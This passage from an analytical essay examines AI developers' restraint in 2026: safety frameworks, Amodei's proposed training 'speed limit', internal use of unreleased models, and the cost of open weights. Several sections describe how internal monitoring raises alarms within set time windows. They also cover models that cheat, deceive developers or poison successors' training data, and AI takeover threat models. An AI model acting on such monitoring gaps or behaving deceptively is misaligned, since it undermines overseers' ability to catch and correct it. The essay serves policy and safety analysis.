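OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent most of this. Williams and colleagues doubted that a company can often drop a safeguard without adding to total misuse, even when a rival's model lacks it, so a company that applied the condition strictly would seldom lower its safeguards. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the condition holds, and nobody has measured d or r well enough to check its decision. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses doubt that the framework commits the company to much, because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that they work.

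Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic issued four revisions of its policy between April and July 2026. But six weeks after giving up its pledge to pause, it announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview, so a weaker promise did not lead to less restraint in that case. The frameworks are good evidence of which arguments a company is prepared to accept, but a poor guide to its next decision.

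### Restraint as an example

One company's restraint can also encourage restraint at others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that when a recruit joins because of one of the company's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

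If he is right, a restriction also reduces harm from products it doesn't cover, a diffusion of benefits that the formula leaves out. Anthropic's own policy commits it to a version of this response. It promises a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard that a competitor adopts, if the burden would be manageable for Anthropic too. But the evidence that rivals respond is an executive's recollection, which supports his own strategy. OpenAI also restricted some specialised models to vetted users in 2026, which fits his account, but it may have done so for its own reasons or under government pressure.

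Amodei concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports one group's conclusion that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. One would expect this if a company that slows down by itself falls behind, which is Amodei's argument for legislation, but a critic can also take it as hypocrisy.

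### Rules for every frontier developer

A law that binds every developer would remove the excuse that a rival is less careful. Amodei's essay of November 2026 proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, summarises the details:

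- Developers would have to assess a frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
- Outside evaluators would have access like an employee's, as bank examiners do.
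- An agency would stop models that reach a dangerous level of ability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for making models safer.

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. A company would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to develop a more capable one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic is adopting a 14-day wait, which may grow. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh. Anthropic gives something up by delaying, so the delay is better evidence of intent than an essay. Yet the voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law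 to impose, which shows how limited even a willing company's restraint is when its competitors are free to continue.

Hours later, OpenAI's leaders published their own essay. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, to be raised only as safeguards prove effective. Parekh points out that they proposed no role for government and no means of enforcement. If one company broke such a limit, the others would again have grounds to relax their own.

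Critics had already objected to Amodei's September essay, his first on the subject. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that the comparison with bank supervision fails because supervisors are effective only when backed by serious penalties. The November plan partly answers this objection, since it would let an agency stop a training run. Until a legislature passes it, though, the evaluators inside Anthropic have only the powers Anthropic gives them.

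Parekh describes a power to block training as close to requiring a licence to train. The two-week suspension of Fable 5 in June suggests how such a power could go wrong, because the government acted in response to a technique that, according to Anthropic's tests, added almost no risk. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to guard against arbitrary or secretive decisions.

An American law would also not cover Chinese developers of open-weight models, such as Moonshot. Amodei proposes seeking a safety agreement with China while restricting its access to advanced chips. Export controls may slow Chinese developers, but they don't require safeguards. A national law could therefore stop American companies from undercutting one another, but misusers could still turn to foreign models, which trail the best closed models by some months.

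The immediate obstacle is political. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a federal bill would still need the president's signature. Amodei wants any federal law to let states go further in most areas.

### What stays inside the company

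A model that the public can't use may still write code, run experiments and help train its successor. Safety frameworks have tended to cover such internal use less thoroughly than public release. Google DeepMind requires an assessment of its safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, but for models that could speed up AI research, it also requires one for high-risk internal use. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only for abilities it rates "Critical", its highest level.

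In the summer of 2026, a failure during development harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, attributes a hack of the company to unreleased AI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls it "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident". Afterwards, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It later stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. Restrictions on customers could not have prevented the incident, because no customer was involved.

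OpenAI previously monitored only the internal work it thought riskiest, but it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more powerful systems, which are meant to raise an alarm within half an hour. For the most serious alarms, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another half hour. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after the first sign of trouble. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a company in a close race has a reason to cut back on it.

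OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a few weeks later the company rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time, which triggered the requirement for safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the end of September, goes further and argues that developers should have to document why a frontier run is safe before they continue it. All this is the company's own account, though it includes unflattering admissions.

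Mills's report, which Axios published on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and said many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be made public safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One proposal was to keep the best models inside the companies and sell only products built on them, for example in science or mathematics.

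Anonymous sources can't show how common a view is, and reporters hear most from people worried enough to talk. Still, many of these employees presumably own shares that would lose value if their company stopped releasing models, so they don't seem to be speaking out of self-interest. The report is good evidence of a serious dispute inside both companies, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are.

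"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. Anthropic's policy partly covers internal use. If the company decides that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. But the waiting period is only 14 days, so such a model could start helping to build its successor about two weeks before the analysis is published.

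### Too dangerous to release, too dangerous to build with

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks companies should not be able to withhold a model from the public while using it for AI research. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he proposes amending Amodei's speed limit so that a company could use a model to build a successor only after the public had been using it for at least 90 days.

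He would still let developers take time to add safeguards. A public model could refuse to help with weapons, cyberattacks or even advanced AI research. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable, the version with safeguards, was also on sale. His rule therefore allows a company to withhold particular uses of a model, but not to keep the whole model back while benefiting from it.

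The first version of Mythos went into internal use on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay that makes a similar case. Fable 5 went on sale 15 weeks later. If each waiting period had started on the first possible day, and the release dates had stayed the same, Anthropic could have begun using Mythos to build its successor on these dates:

| Rule | Earliest date |
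|---|---|
| No waiting period | 24 February |
| Anthropic's voluntary 14 days | 10 March |
| Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days | 25 April to 25 May |
| Patel's 90 days of public use | 7 September |

The last date ignores the suspension of Fable 5 in June. In reality, Anthropic would probably have released the model sooner to start the clock. That is partly what Patel wants, but it could also lead a company to rush its safeguards or give defenders less time to prepare. A restricted release like Project Glasswing would not count as public use.

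Patel's main argument is that before a company lets a model build its successor, it must solve every problem it would have to solve before a public release. He argues that if the company's monitors can't catch a customer making a bioweapon, the company can't rely on them to catch AI agents poisoning the next model's training data. He compares a company that withholds a model for safety but uses it internally to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park but leaves it at home with the baby.

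The risk that people will misuse a model and the risk that the model itself will misbehave can occur separately. A model that faithfully does whatever its user asks and knows how to make a pathogen would be very dangerous if millions of strangers could use it, since some of them would spend weeks looking for a jailbreak. It would be far less dangerous if only a few hundred vetted researchers could use it, because none of them is likely to ask for a pathogen and the company can read everything they type. A different model might know little biology but have learned to cheat whenever it expects to get away with it. Customers might get only some bad code from it, but the same habit could do lasting damage if the model were used to train a more powerful one.

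Companies already treat internal and external deployment differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* pairs internal deployment with close monitoring and tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). For external deployment, it focuses on protection against misuse and large-scale misbehaviour. A company can also monitor its own research more closely than it can monitor every customer, and customers may object to such close monitoring.

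The strength of Patel's argument depends on why a company is withholding its model. The argument is weak against Anthropic's stated reason for restricting Mythos Preview, which was that outsiders would use it for hacking. It is much stronger against the companies in the Axios report, where one researcher feared that models smarter than people could trick them. If a company can't tell whether a model is deceiving it, using that model to help develop the next one is hard to defend and could cause more damage than any single customer could.

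Ninety days of public use may also reveal less than Patel hopes. If the public version refuses to do AI research, which he would allow, customers won't see how it behaves in the work that worries him most. They could still discover a general tendency to lie or cheat, but a capable model that hides its intentions from its developers could presumably hide them from customers too.

### Scrutiny and power

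Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. As progress speeds up, the same release delay means a larger gap in ability. If models gain two points a month on some test, a company that releases them three months after building them has a private lead of six points. At four points a month, the lead is twelve. The delay may also grow, because preparing a release takes work on safeguards, products and legal questions that doesn't help the company's own research. Once AI starts to replace office workers, each release could provoke a public reaction that internal use would not.

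Outsiders would then know less about the most capable systems. By testing products they could use, they have found problems that companies missed. For example, Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, and Check Point's found a leak in Lockdown Mode. Patel also argues that public releases show voters and governments how fast the technology is moving, whereas they learn about internal models mainly from press reports like the one in Axios.

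The more serious worry is that a company with a much better model than anyone else's can gain power by keeping its advantages in research, business or hacking to itself. *Beware delaying public deployment* considers the extreme case, in which a misaligned AI, or a small group of people controlling an AI, takes over. The internal model's goals when it automates AI research will shape its successors, so a safety check just before public release may come too late. The essay therefore recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows the model's development and internal use.

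According to the paper, holding a model back probably reduces misuse over weeks or months, has unclear effects over one to five years, and is likely to be harmful in the longer term because society is less prepared. The paper also allows that the best policy against misuse might be to give defenders a permanent lead and never release the most capable model, though this would be expensive and require great discipline. It says perhaps the largest drawback of openness is that other developers can use a public model for their own AI research, or train on its answers, which speeds up the race.

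Much of this reasoning concerns systems that don't yet exist, and the essay illustrates it with a fictional scenario, *AI 2027*. But the incentive it describes already exists. Some laws, including California's SB 53, require certain safety reports before a developer releases a frontier model to the public, so a company can delay that work by keeping the model to itself. Amodei's plan would reduce this problem by requiring assessments when training or internal use begins.

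Embedded evaluators could restore some of the scrutiny without a public release. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with them. They can see internal models and training records that customers can't, but there are few of them, and their access doesn't give anyone else the benefits of the model. Even if they discover that a company is misusing its lead, they can't take it away.

### Open weights and safety research

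The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* weighs the deaths that publishing a model's weights could cause against the risks it could reduce. It was written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model would significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The essay estimates that open-weight models with that ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-protected closed models had it.

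The figure is an average over many years, only a few of which have a pandemic. COVID killed about 30 million people, and the essay assumes that the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would give 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching the estimate requires an increase of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics deadlier than COVID. The essay calls the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many competent bioterrorists there are.

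The essay weighs this against the chance that AI systems escape human control, estimating the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and the expected deaths from AI at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights could lower the takeover risk because researchers outside the companies could retrain the models and study their inner workings, and because the public would become more aware of what AI can do. The essay concludes that the benefits of releasing weights probably outweigh the deaths it would cause. But it does not advocate such releases, describing them as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain.

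The comparison depends almost entirely on the second estimate. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, or 16,000 times the annual toll from open weights. If open models reduced the larger danger by even one part in 16,000, they would offset a year of those deaths. No one could measure an effect that small, or even be sure that it was a reduction, since open weights also help other developers build more powerful systems. For someone who thinks the expected toll from AI is a thousand times lower, open models would have to remove a sixteenth of the danger each year to offset the same deaths, which is a much stronger claim.

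It is also unclear whether safety researchers need the largest open models. One reader said they had barely used the full versions of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and worked mostly with much smaller models, which become dangerous later. According to the essay, the case for open weights would be much weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, and its conclusion would reverse for models that can speed up AI research by about half or survive and copy themselves without human help. A developer that withholds its weights could therefore preserve much of the research benefit by letting outside researchers retrain and examine the model under supervision, though this would do little for public awareness.
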